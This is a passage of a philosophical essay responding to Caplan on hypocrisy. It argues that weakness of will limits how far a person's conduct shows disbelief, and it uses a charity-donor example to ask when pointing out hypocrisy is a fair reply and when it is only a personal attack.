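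Caplan should add weakness of will to the exceptions. His examples of positive hypocrisy include a severe alcoholic who says he would never do anything to hurt his family, and people who say that a certain sin leads to hell but commit it anyway. All of them may believe what they say and still give in to temptation. A smoker who says that smoking causes cancer almost certainly believes it. The vegan example is more convincing because the claim covers taste, price and health, so someone who believed it would have few ordinary reasons to eat meat. Conduct is strong evidence of disbelief only when believing the claim would leave a person little motive to act as she does.

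Even then, her disbelief counts against the claim only as far as she is likely to know the truth. If she works for the gala charity and privately sends her own money elsewhere, other people should take her choice seriously as evidence, but it is very weak evidence if she has only heard a rumour about the charity.

Lack of integrity can also make a speaker less credible in general, but Caplan thinks the effect is weak because nearly everyone is sometimes hypocritical. He would hardly trust an economist's research less because the economist was a divorced Catholic. When others can check a claim themselves, the speaker's credibility doesn't matter.

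Suppose the donor tells a friend that Charity A saves twenty times as many lives as the gala, and the friend replies, "But you go to the gala every year." If the figures come from an independent evaluation the friend could read, the reply is only a personal attack. But if the donor offers to collect her friends' money and pass it on to Charity A, and they can't confirm that it arrives, they have good reason to ask where her own money goes.
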